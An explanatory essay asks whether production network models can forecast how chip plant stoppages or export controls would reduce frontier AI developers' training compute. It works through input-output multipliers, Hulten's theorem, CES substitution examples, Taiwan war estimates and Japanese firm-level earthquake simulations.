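# Can production network models forecast how a chip plant failure or an export control would cut frontier AI training compute?

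## The forecast, the models and the AI hardware chain

A production network is the web of firms or industries that supply one another. Economists model these networks to trace how a stoppage in one part affects the rest. If a factory burns down, for example, its customers run out of parts, and then their customers run short too. In some simulations, the losses elsewhere are many times the loss at the factory. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on such a network. They need very large numbers of specialised processors, and a few firms, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, make the processors, the memory used with them and the machines needed to manufacture both. An earthquake could stop production at one of these firms' plants, or a government could ban some of their sales.

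A production network model would have to forecast how much, and when, the training compute of the leading AI developers would fall if a given chip plant stopped for a given time or a government barred a given export. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods abroad or requires a license for it. The leading developers here are the five American ones in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match it on paper. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 ranged from 615,000 for SpaceXAI to about 1.74 million for OpenAI.

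A "fall" in compute here means a shortfall against the path it would have taken without the shock. By the same estimates, OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a shock could do serious damage and still leave the company with more computing power than it had the year before. An export control could either lower or raise frontier compute, because taking components from one group of buyers can leave more for another. After the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, Chinese demand collapsed, and four American chip designers took nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

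### A network of four firms

Suppose glassmaker A sells only to a lamp maker, C, and glassmaker B sells only to a car maker, D. Each glassmaker produces €10 million of glass a year, C produces €20 million of lamps and D produces €100 million of cars. Neither C nor D can work without glass, and neither can find another source.

Suppose A closes for a year. The €10 million of missing glass is the direct effect: output lost where the shock strikes. C now has nothing to put in its lamps and loses €20 million of output, which is the indirect effect, the loss elsewhere that arises because the shock spreads through supply links. This shock has moved downstream, towards customers who lack inputs. Shocks also move upstream, towards suppliers who lose orders. If C closed instead, A would have plenty of glass and nobody to sell it to. (Usage varies: *Inequality in economic shock exposures across the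 global firm-level supply network* (2021) reserves "direct" for losses that reach a firm through its immediate supplier or customer, and C's loss would count as direct there.)

Most economic data do not show the four firms. An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry, so it merges A and B into a single glass industry that sells half its output to lamp makers and half to car makers. When A closes, the glass industry loses half its output, and a model run on the table spreads the shortage evenly. It predicts a loss of €10 million of lamps and €50 million of cars, or €60 million in all, and predicts the same loss if B closes. A firm-level network, in which each node is a single firm, predicts a loss of €20 million if A closes and €100 million if B closes.

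*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) uses an example of eleven firms in five industries to show how industry-level data can hide the effect of a particular firm's failure. When one industry's output is cut by a quarter, an industry further downstream loses 16.7% of its production according to the industry table. In the firm-level network, it loses either nothing or 33%, depending on which firm failed. The usual industry categories are also coarse for forecasting AI compute. The paper's classification puts every maker of "computer, electronic and optical products" in one group, so a plant that makes AI processors would be grouped with many firms that have quite different customers.

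Even firm-level models may be too coarse, because the forecast is about a single chip plant, or fab, and a large chipmaker runs several. *Beyond Firms and Industries* (2024) compared simulations on networks of firms with simulations on networks of plants, and found that disruptions spread further in the plant networks.

### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

The chain starts with design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, and most of them leave the manufacturing to others, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips for all of them except Huawei, which export controls have pushed into a separate manufacturing chain.

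TSMC in turn buys its most complex tools from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. ASML differs from the suppliers below because a fab that already has its machines can keep working without new ones, as long as spare parts and servicing last. A ban on exporting the machines would therefore limit future capacity first, while a ban on exporting finished chips would reduce supply immediately.

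TSMC uses these machines to make logic wafers, discs of silicon that carry many copies of the processor. Each copy is called a die once it is cut out. AI chips use advanced logic, which here means manufacturing processes of about 5 nanometres and below. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and the American company Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

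Advanced packaging joins the processor die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The finished AI chip consists of the processor, memory and package.

Server assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta then mount the chips in machines with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling, and the machines go to data centres. Google and Meta own most of theirs, and SpaceXAI built its Colossus sites in Memphis, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A shock to the chip supply therefore reaches these two of the five developers through the cloud companies' decisions about what to buy and which tenants get the new machines.

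The middle of this chain is close to what economists call Leontief production, production in fixed proportions, where the scarcest input sets the output. If one AI chip needs *d* processor dies, *m* stacks of memory and *p* units of packaging capacity, then dies *D*, stacks *M* and packaging capacity *P* allow

AI chips = min(*D*/*d*, *M*/*m*, *P*/*p*).

A company that is short of memory cannot make more AI chips with spare processor dies, so losing a tenth of the dies may cut AI chip output by a tenth or not at all, depending on whether dies were the scarce input that month. The scarce input changes over time. According to Epoch AI's component estimates, the main bottleneck was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that.

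The order of the steps also largely determines when a stoppage would affect data centres. In its estimates of component supply, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC fabricates the dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before, with the memory in hand by then. Installation adds to the delay. CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and paid use in May 2025, though only weeks by the end of that year. If installation takes a full quarter, a stoppage at a logic fab would affect data centres after nearly seven months and a stoppage in packaging after about five. Either effect would come later if companies in the supply chain had stocks to draw down.

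### Why the stock moves slowly

Developers train models on the compute stock, which is the total computing capacity of the AI chips installed at a given time. Next quarter's stock equals this quarter's stock plus new installations minus retirements. A fab stoppage affects only new installations.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter. The remaining 4 million are about one quarter's sales. If an accident had halved those sales, the installed stock a quarter later would have been about 18 million rather than 20 million, or about 10% lower.

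Old chips soften the effect of a supply cut because they stay in service. OpenAI mostly rents under long contracts, so its chips remain in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Among leading chip designs, the median time between release and the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years. But old chips help less than they would in a slow-growing industry. The world's stock of AI compute about tripled during 2025, so a year with no new chips would have left it at around a third of the level it reached.

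One more step separates the stock from training compute. The operations that go into a training run are roughly

number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time.

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A hundred thousand of them running at 30% of their peak for 90 days perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a SpaceXAI model, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A developer with fewer chips than it planned for can still complete the same run by training for longer.

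A developer can also take chips from other work. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and development and serving its users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final runs that produce released models. A developer that lost a tenth of its expected capacity could protect its next big model entirely by running fewer experiments. A production network model can at most forecast the shortfall in chip supply and, with some added bookkeeping, in the stock of chips, but managers at five companies decide how much of that shortfall reduces training compute.

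### Two assumptions on trial

Two assumptions determine what a production network model predicts. The first is about how easily a customer can replace a lost supplier, and the second is that the network in the model resembles the real one. The forecast's reliability depends on the evidence for each.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no replacement is possible, as in Leontief production. Models also need a rule for replacing one supplier of an input with another. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) introduced the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*. The index is the share of a network's total output that is lost in a model if a given firm stops and no other firm takes over its output and demand. Within the simulation, they assume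 that a supplier with a small market share is easier to replace than one with a large share. That is a sensible rule of thumb for a whole economy, but how easily a chip plant can be replaced depends heavily on how long a customer needs to move its design to another fab, which market share does not measure.

During the pandemic, shortages of basic chips that normally sell for a few cents each stalled production of far more valuable goods. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) contrasts this with equilibrium models, in which prices adjust until supply meets demand. In those models, the chip becomes more expensive, the price of a car barely moves, and the shortage has very little effect. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, also sees the danger as losing an input altogether rather than paying more for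 it.

The other case is helium, which fabs need to cool wafers. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, it cut off the Persian Gulf's helium exports, about a third of the world's supply. If every buyer had received a third less and fabs used helium in fixed proportions, chip output would have fallen by a third. In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Epoch AI judged it unlikely that AI chip production would stop at all, because chipmakers earn enough to outbid other users. Epoch AI reasoned through the supply chain one input at a time, without a network model. The predicted loss from the same shock is either a third or nothing, depending on how the remaining helium is allocated.

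*Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023) reports that the world has more than 300 million firms, with an estimated 13 billion supply links between them. The most complete maps of these links come from value-added tax records, which show nearly every domestic sale from one firm to another. The paper lists the countries that researchers had mapped this way, including Belgium, Hungary, Chile and Ecuador. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not on the list, and the United States has no value-added tax. The national maps are also not connected to one another, although an AI chip crosses several borders before it is used.

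In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract supply links between chip firms from the firms' archived websites. They then compared the results with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the firms that appear in both sources, the websites yielded 1,692 supply links and the database 3,031. Only 380 links appeared in both, about 22% of those from the websites. That overlap is far larger than chance would produce, and when Köse and colleagues checked the language model against pages that people had labelled, it rarely reported links that weren't there. Each source therefore probably misses a large part of the real network, and a simulation can't pass a shock along a missing link. Even the links that both sources record don't show how much one firm buys from the other,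 or whether it could manage without those purchases.

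## What economic theory predicts when a critical input is lost

Economic theories differ most on how well firms manage without a lost input, and the difference is large enough to determine the forecast. If half of the world's advanced packaging capacity disappeared, standard formulas using the same cost data would predict a fall in AI chip output of between about 8% and 50%. The formulas make different assumptions about how easily other inputs can replace packaging and how fast workers and machines can move to where the shortage is.

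### The input-output multiplier

Wassily Leontief, the economist who pioneered input-output tables in the 1930s, gave economists their oldest method of adding up indirect effects. Let the matrix *A* hold the value of each input that an industry needs for one euro of its output. Total output *x* must cover what industries use up, *Ax*, plus what final buyers take, *f*. Hence

*x* = *Ax* + *f*, and therefore *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*,

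where *I* is the identity matrix. Economists call (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. It equals the endless sum *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, in which each term adds the suppliers one step further up the chain.

Suppose steelmakers need 30 cents of electricity for each euro of steel, and power companies need 10 cents of steel for each euro of electricity. If foreign buyers cancel €100 million of steel orders, steel output falls by that amount. Steelmakers then buy €30 million less electricity, so power companies buy €3 million less steel, which reduces electricity demand by another €0.9 million, and so on. Total output across the two industries falls by about €134 million, a multiplier of 1.34.

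The calculation assumes that every industry buys its inputs in fixed proportions and that prices don't change. It also starts from lost orders, so it traces losses upstream to suppliers. If a steel mill burned down, the multiplier would include the power company's lost sales to the mill but not the lost output of a car maker that has no steel. When a chip plant stops, computing power falls because of the losses to the plant's customers, which the multiplier leaves out.

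The multiplier also cannot easily produce the very large indirect losses that some firm-level simulations find. If every industry spends half its revenue on inputs from other industries, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Losses many times the original loss require customers to stop work because they lack an input.

### Small shocks and Hulten's theorem

A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 covers the effect of a small productivity shock on the whole economy, customers included. For a competitive economy,

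percentage change in GDP ≈ (sales of the input ÷ GDP) × percentage change in the productivity of making it.

If an input's sales equal 1% of GDP and its makers become 10% less productive, GDP falls by about 0.1%. This estimate does not depend on the number of customers, the length of the supply chain or the ease of finding a substitute.

The details of the production network drop out because firms in an efficient economy have already put each worker and machine where it is worth most. Moving a few of them to another use therefore gains or loses almost nothing. After a small shock, the economy can replace the missing units at roughly the current price, and the cost of doing so is the whole loss. David Baqaee, in an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), shows how odd this result is with two American examples. Electricity production and the retailer Walmart each have sales of roughly 3% of GDP,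 so the theory predicts that a 1% fall in productivity at either would do the same damage.

Applied to AI hardware, the theorem shows that GDP reveals little about compute, because a shock that might seriously affect AI developers would barely change world output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on AI chip components in 2025, which is about 0.05% of world GDP. A 10% fall in productivity across the production of those components would reduce world GDP by about $5 billion, or 0.005%.

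The same reasoning applies to AI chips, with chip output in place of GDP and a component's share of the chip's cost in place of its sales share. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component costs in the last quarter of 2025, packaging 15%, logic dies 13%, and auxiliary parts such as substrates and power delivery 10%. A 1% loss of memory should then reduce AI chip output by about 0.63%, and a 1% loss of packaging by about 0.15%.

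AI chips probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. It assumes that prices equal the cost of making one more unit, but only a handful of firms sell the key components, so they may be able to charge more. Baqaee notes that when sellers charge markups, the shape of the network and the ease of substitution matter even for small shocks. Memory is also rationed, because all three large makers have effectively sold out. Epoch AI notes reports that major customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which suggests that another stack of memory is worth more to them than its price. If so, memory's share of costs understates how much output would fall if a stack were lost.

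### Large losses of inputs that are hard to replace

In a 2013 speech, former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers mocked the careless use of an input's share of the economy to estimate the damage from losing it. He imagined economists explaining after a vast power failure that electricity was only 4% of the economy, so losing 80% of it could not have reduced output by more than about 3%, while everyone else could see that there was little economic activity without electricity. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) quotes the speech at length.

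Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out what happens beyond small shocks. Their answer turns on how an input's share of sales changes as it becomes scarce. When electricity runs short, its price rises faster than its quantity falls, so buyers spend a growing share of their income on it, and each further unit lost costs more than the one before. If Walmart became less productive, shoppers would go to other stores. Walmart's share would shrink, and further trouble there would matter less and less. In symbols, if *S* is the sales share and *a* the logarithmic change in productivity, then

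change in log GDP ≈ *S* × *a* + ½ × (d*S*/d*a*) × *a*².

The first term comes from Hulten's theorem. When an input is hard to replace, *S* rises as productivity falls, so d*S*/d*a* is negative. The second term therefore makes the loss from a fall in productivity larger and the gain from a rise smaller.

Baqaee and Farhi found that this correction almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Its size depends both on how easy oil is to replace and on how quickly workers and capital can move into the disrupted industry, so two economies with identical technology can lose quite different amounts.

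Epoch AI's cost shares have moved as the theory predicts for scarce inputs. Memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 as it became the bottleneck, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% as its shortage eased. But this is weak evidence, because the chips also changed. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, up from 141 in the older H200, so designers would have spent more on memory even if its price had stayed constant.

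### Why shocks to hub suppliers do not average out

Economists long had another reason to ignore trouble at single suppliers. They expected good and bad luck to cancel out in a large economy. If *n* equally important industries fluctuate independently, the fluctuations in their total output shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. If each industry's output typically swings by 10%, total output would swing by 1% with 100 industries and by 0.1% with 10,000.

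Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this argument fails when some industries supply far more of the economy than others. In their model the logarithm of GDP is a weighted sum of the industries' productivity shocks, with weights

*v* = (*α*/*n*) [*I* − (1 − *α*)*W*′]⁻¹**1**.

Here *α* is labour's share of costs, *W* records how each industry divides its spending on inputs, *W*′ is *W* with rows and columns swapped, and **1** is a column of ones. The bracketed term is again a Leontief inverse, but this one describes how productivity shocks spread downstream.

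The extreme case is a star, in which one industry is the only supplier of all the others. With *n* industries and a labour share of *α*, the hub's weight is (1 − *α*) + *α*/*n*, which never falls below 1 − *α*. If *α* is one half, a 10% change in the hub's productivity changes total output by about 5%, whether the economy has a hundred industries or a million.

The American economy falls between the star and one in which all industries are equally important suppliers. From a table of 474 industries in 1997, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that fluctuations in total output shrink more slowly than 1/*n*^0.15 as the number of industries, *n*, grows. Dividing the economy into a hundred times as many industries would therefore cut those fluctuations by at most half, whereas the older argument implies a cut of nine tenths.

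They also found that two economies can have the same number of large suppliers, with the same number of customers each, and still behave very differently if the large suppliers in one of them all depend on a common supplier. In their example, the head of Ford asked the US Senate in 2008 to rescue his competitors, General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies shared so many suppliers and dealers that a collapse of the other two could have halted Ford's production within days. The AI chip supply chain has a similar structure. A data centre owner that splits its orders between Nvidia and AMD still depends on TSMC, which makes the processors for both.

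The model gives good reason to worry about hubs, but a poor estimate of the damage if a hub such as TSMC stops. Acemoglu and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at one, which means that buyers always spend the same share of their budget on each input, whatever its price. A hub's weight is then just its share of total sales, as in Hulten's theorem.

### A halted production line

Elliott and Jackson argue that all of these approaches describe an economy that has had time to adjust, and that the damage from a plant closure occurs before then. In the short run, firms keep their suppliers, contracts fix prices, and workers stay where they are, even if they have no work. In the medium run, prices move and scarce goods go to the buyers who value them most. In the long run, workers also change jobs, and in the very long run, firms adopt new production methods.

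The short-run calculation proceeds in rounds. It starts from the flows of goods before the shock and cuts the output of the affected producers. Deliveries to all their customers fall by the same percentage. Each customer then produces only as much as its scarcest input allows and passes the shortfall on to its own customers. The rounds continue until nothing changes. If the network contains loops, in which a firm indirectly supplies its own suppliers, this may take many rounds.

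GDP can fall much more in the short run than in the long run. In one of their small examples, spending on a raw material equals a fifth of GDP, and its production becomes 10% less efficient. In the long run, workers move into producing the raw material, and GDP falls by 2.2%. In the short run, they can't move, so the full 10% shortage passes through the supply chain and GDP falls by 10%.

Elliott and Jackson apply the same comparison to integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion a year. The long-run loss depends on how much buyers spend on the circuits, so a 5% fall in productivity makes them about 5% more expensive and costs the world about $25 billion. The short-run loss depends on the value of all the final goods that contain circuits, directly or indirectly, which is about $5 trillion. A 5% shortage stops 5% of the production of those goods, a loss of about $250 billion.

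According to Elliott and Jackson, an ordinary equilibrium model can't capture the short run, even with the elasticity of substitution set close to zero. In their raw-material example, recipes are rigid in both cases, yet the loss is 2.2% in one and 10% in the other. They also imagine a pandemic that closes the makers of some input for a quarter of a year. An equilibrium model would treat this as a fall in productivity to three quarters of its old level, and in its solution producers would hire more people to make the input. That is impossible in a real pandemic, so a quarter of the year's supply is lost, along with up to a quarter of the goods that need it. A fire in a chip plant is similar, because extra staff can't make wafers in a destroyed building.

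The short-run calculation also has a simple upper limit. If a shock removes a fraction *δ* of some producers' output, then

share of GDP lost ≤ *δ* × (value of all final goods that depend on those producers ÷ GDP).

The limit is exact if the shock hits every producer of the input equally and all producers of any given good use the same set of inputs. It is also exact if the network has no loops and every path from raw materials to the affected final goods runs through the producers that were hit. Otherwise the true loss can be smaller. Suppose AI chip makers buy a third of their memory from each of three companies, and one of those companies stops all production. Every AI chip depends on that company to some extent, so the upper limit is a loss of all AI chip output, but the round-by-round calculation gives a loss of one third.

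Shutting down all of TSMC's advanced packaging would come close to the exact case, because TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI. Shutting down one building would not, unless the other buildings did different work.

How much AI chip output recovers in the medium run depends on how much of the scarce input less valuable users have to give up. They have plenty of logic wafers. The four big American AI chip designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking chips. If a fifth of all leading-edge wafers were lost and everyone's supply fell by the same share, AI chip output would fall by up to a fifth. If the AI chip designers could outbid the phone makers, it might not fall at all. Outbidding other users would help much less with memory, because the same four companies were already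 buying nearly all of it.

Export controls break the assumption that everyone loses the same share, because a government chooses who goes without. Elliott and Jackson treat such cases separately, measuring one country's power over another by how much of the other's GDP it can destroy for each percent of its own that it sacrifices. That power is greatest when a country can withhold something that adds little value at home but that many valuable foreign products need. They give China's rare-earth metals and magnets as an example. The same logic applies to forecasting compute, but a modeller would have to measure the loss in compute rather than GDP and trace which other buyers receive the withheld chips or memory.

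### Half of the world's advanced packaging

A standard formula makes it possible to compare these theories on one AI input. Economists call it the CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. Suppose a fraction *q* of packaging capacity survives, while memory, logic dies and everything else remain available in the old quantities. With *s* for packaging's share of component costs and *σ* for the elasticity of substitution,

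AI chip output ÷ former output = [*s* × *q*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *s*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

At an elasticity of one, the formula becomes *q*^*s*. As the elasticity approaches zero, production approaches the Leontief case, in which inputs are used in fixed proportions and output falls to *q*.

If *q* = 0.5, *s* = 0.15 and the elasticity is 0.5, both exponents are −1. The bracket is then 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 = 1.15, so output falls to 1/1.15, or 87% of its former level. The table gives the results for other elasticities, and for losing half of the logic dies or half of the memory instead.

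| Elasticity of substitution | Half of packaging lost (15% of cost) | Half of memory lost (63%) | Half of logic dies lost (13%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% fall in AI chips | 35% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 39% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 47% | 37% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Hulten's approximation, stretched far beyond the small shocks it was meant for, would give 15% of 50%, or 7.5%, for packaging.

At an elasticity of substitution of 1, memory appears more than three times as critical as packaging because chip designers spend over four times as much on it. At an elasticity of zero, cost shares make no difference. Most of the change occurs at low elasticities. Lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.5 adds three percentage points to the predicted loss from a packaging shortage, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 25. An analyst who knows only that substitution is "difficult" can therefore estimate the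 loss only very roughly.

Uncertainty about packaging's cost matters much less. Epoch AI gives a range of 11% to 19% for packaging's share when only the cost of packaging varies. At an elasticity of 0.1, that range changes the predicted loss only from 36% to 40%. A larger problem is deciding which costs to count. The shares are of the chip's cost alone and exclude networking, cooling, buildings and other data centre costs. If chip components made up half of a data centre's cost, packaging's share would drop to 7.5% and the predicted loss at an elasticity of one would drop from 10% to 5%, even though the data centre would need just as much packaging.

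The formula can also be used to check Elliott and Jackson's objection. It gives a 50% loss at zero elasticity because it caps the quantity of packaging. Suppose instead packaging becomes half as productive, but money and workers can move freely into it. Each chip then needs twice as much packaging effort, which raises its cost from 100 to 115. The same total resources produce 1/1.15 as many chips, a fall of 13%. So at zero elasticity the loss can be 13% or 50%, depending on whether anyone can build more packaging capacity in time.

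The bottom row of the table is the most plausible for the first months after a plant stops, because designing a new chip takes time. The elasticity should rise over longer periods, and Elliott and Jackson cite disaster studies that found inputs hard to replace over a quarter but somewhat replaceable over a year. Even with fixed proportions, the leading designers might lose less than half their output if half of CoWoS supply were lost. They use roughly 80% to 85% of that supply, so if they bought everything that remained, their output would fall by about 40% and smaller customers would get nothing.

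### Forecasts of losing Taiwan's chips

The best-known forecasts of a major chip disruption use industry tables and concern Taiwan. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg, estimated that a war over the island would cost about $10 trillion, or 10.2% of world GDP. In February 2026 it put the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP. In the later study, GDP falls by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China, 14.7% in Japan and 23% in South Korea. For Taiwan itself, the analysts assumed a fall of 40%, based on other modern wars.

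Both studies start with the share of the world's chip capacity that would be lost. In the 2026 figures, Taiwan accounts for 62% of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. The analysts then assume that industries using chips cut production in line with the missing supply, which they call the "golden screw" assumption, after a part without which production stops. They use OECD input-output tables to estimate the effects on other industries, such as lower metal output when car production slows.

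| | January 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced electronics, blockade | 60% fall in output | 60% |
| Advanced electronics, war | 85% | 75% (outside China) |
| Other chip-using industries, blockade | 35% | 30% |
| Other chip-using industries, war | 62% | 65% (outside China) |
| World GDP, war | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| World GDP, war, if all chip-using production stops | 14% | more than 15% |

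Much like Elliott and Jackson's short run, the middle of this calculation ties production to chip supply and allows no substitution. Bloomberg Economics holds this assumption for a full year, although stockpiles and new suppliers could reduce the loss within that time. The last row shows the opposite risk, that the estimate is too low. If every product contained at least one chip that only Taiwan makes, losing 62% of advanced chips could stop all production of the goods that need them. Assuming a complete stop instead of proportional cuts raises the 2026 estimate by more than half.

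Much of the $10.6 trillion headline loss comes from causes other than missing chips. Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of value a year, so even a 75% fall in all of them would cost about $4.5 trillion, less than half of the total. The rest comes from effects on other industries, a complete halt to trade between the United States and China, disrupted shipping and a shock to financial markets. The 2026 study avoids one kind of double counting by including only the larger loss when an industry loses both chips and export orders.

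Both studies forecast GDP rather than lost computing capacity. The 2026 study also forecasts sales for some products, and these forecasts vary widely within the same industry. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, because only Taiwan makes the processors it needs. PC market revenue would fall by 30% to 40%, partly because Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors. The tables group phones, PCs and AI servers into one industry, so the 75% fall in wartime output is an average over goods with very different prospects. Applying the 60% blockade figure to AI chips would assume that 40% of the supply survives. That might be far too optimistic if nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging is in Taiwan, or too pessimistic if AI companies can outbid other buyers for the remaining chips.

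## Simulations of failures on real firm networks

Simulations on firm-level networks follow individual companies rather than the broad industry groups used in the Taiwan forecasts. One family of models, by the Japanese researchers Hiroyasu Inoue and Yasuyuki Todo, tracks nearly a million firms from day to day as their inventories run out. The other is the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI), which Diem and colleagues used to calculate how much output Hungary would lose if any one of its firms stopped producing. Both assume that a firm needs its essential inputs in fixed proportions. They differ in how they treat time and in how a customer replaces a lost supplier.

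### A day in the Japanese model

Inoue and Todo (2018), in *Firm-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption Triggered by Actual and Predicted Earthquakes*, adapted a model that the economist Stéphane Hallegatte had used to estimate the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Hallegatte had no data on which firms supplied which, so he used random networks. Inoue and Todo used data from Tokyo Shoko Research, which asks Japanese firms to name their suppliers and customers. After dropping firms without sales figures, they had 887,715 firms and 3.2 million supply links. The data don't show how much one firm buys from another, so they estimated it by dividing each supplier's sales among its customers according to the customers' size, then scaling the results to match Japan's input-output table.

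Each simulated day starts with orders. A firm orders from each supplier

order = *A* × *r* + (*n* × *A* × *r* − *S*) ÷ *τ*.

Here *A* is the firm's normal daily purchase from that supplier, *r* is the demand it met the day before as a share of normal output, *S* is its stock of the supplier's product, and *n* is the number of days' stock it wants to hold. The first term replaces what the firm expects to use, and the second refills its stock. Inoue and Todo set *τ* to six, so each day a firm tries to close a sixth of any gap between the stock it has and the stock it wants.

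Next, each firm produces as much as its scarcest constraint allows:

output = min(undamaged capacity, demand, normal output × stock of input ÷ normal daily use of input),

where the last term applies to every input separately. A firm with nine days' stock can run normally for about nine days after deliveries of an input stop, and then it halts. Firms in the same industry make the same product in the model, so a customer that already buys steel from two mills can lean on the second when the first fails. It can't look for a third. No mill can exceed its output from before the disaster either, so the second mill can send one customer more only if others take less.

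A supplier that can't fill all its orders has to ration. In Hallegatte's model, every customer receives the same share of its usual delivery. Inoue and Todo thought this exaggerated the damage, since a 10% loss of capacity at some firms could then paralyse the whole network. In their model, the supplier first satisfies the customers whose orders have fallen furthest. Suppose a mill normally delivers 100 tonnes a day to each of two firms and 100 to consumers. It can now make only 200, and the orders are for 60, 70 and 100. It delivers 60 to each of the three, then another 10 to each of the two still waiting. Both firms get everything they ordered, and consumers bear the whole shortage of 30 tonnes. This rule leaves out prices and contracts, which largely determine who gets scarce memory or packaging for AI chips.

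Finally, damaged firms recover. Each stands idle for a fixed number of days, after which

*δ*(today) = (1 − *ζγ*) × *δ*(yesterday),

where *δ* is the share of its capacity still out of action, *γ* is the recovery rate and *ζ* is the share of its trading partners that are undamaged. Inoue and Todo added *ζ* because damaged firms with partners outside the disaster area had recovered faster in 2011.

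### Fitting the model to the 2011 earthquake

The first test case was the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011. No published data show the damage at every firm, so Inoue and Todo drew each firm's damage at random from survey statistics, with heavier losses along the coast. They placed each firm at its headquarters, even if its factories were elsewhere, and ran the simulation 30 times.

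They then chose the average stock, the number of idle days and the recovery rate by trying all 8,400 combinations on a grid and keeping the one whose simulated output best followed Japan's monthly industrial production index. That combination was nine days of stock, six idle days and a recovery rate of 2.5% a day. At that rate, a firm whose partners are all undamaged regains half of its lost capacity in 28 days and 90% in 91 days. If half of its partners are damaged too, regaining the first half takes about 55 days.

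Because Inoue and Todo fitted these numbers to the 2011 data, the good match with 2011 is weak evidence that the model could have forecast the loss. The fitted numbers also reflect anything else that reduced production that spring, such as the power shortages after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Inoue and Todo left those shortages out of the model and list them as a possible refinement, so their results probably count some of the damage from the shortages as supply-chain damage. The index they matched covers only mining and manufacturing, and they warn that it may overstate the fall in output. They could see no change in GDP, which also reflects emergency imports and government spending.

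The recovery rate has a very large effect on simulated losses. When Inoue and Todo applied the same earthquake damage with ten days of stock and no recovery, Japan's simulated value added fell almost to zero. In *Propagation of economic shocks through supply chains*, they report that with recovery, the supply-chain loss was 2.3% of annual GDP, compared with 0.02% at the damaged firms. Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026) report another estimate in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, that Japan's GDP growth fell by only about half a percentage point the following year.

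The simulated damage spreads quickly because Japanese firms are close together in the network. *The propagation of the economic impact through supply chains* (Inoue and Todo, 2020), which uses a later version of the data, found that any two firms are on average 4.8 supply links apart. Nearly half of all firms also belong to one large group in which every firm directly or indirectly supplies every other. A shortage in this group can travel in a loop back to where it started, and in some runs production began to recover after two months and then dropped again.

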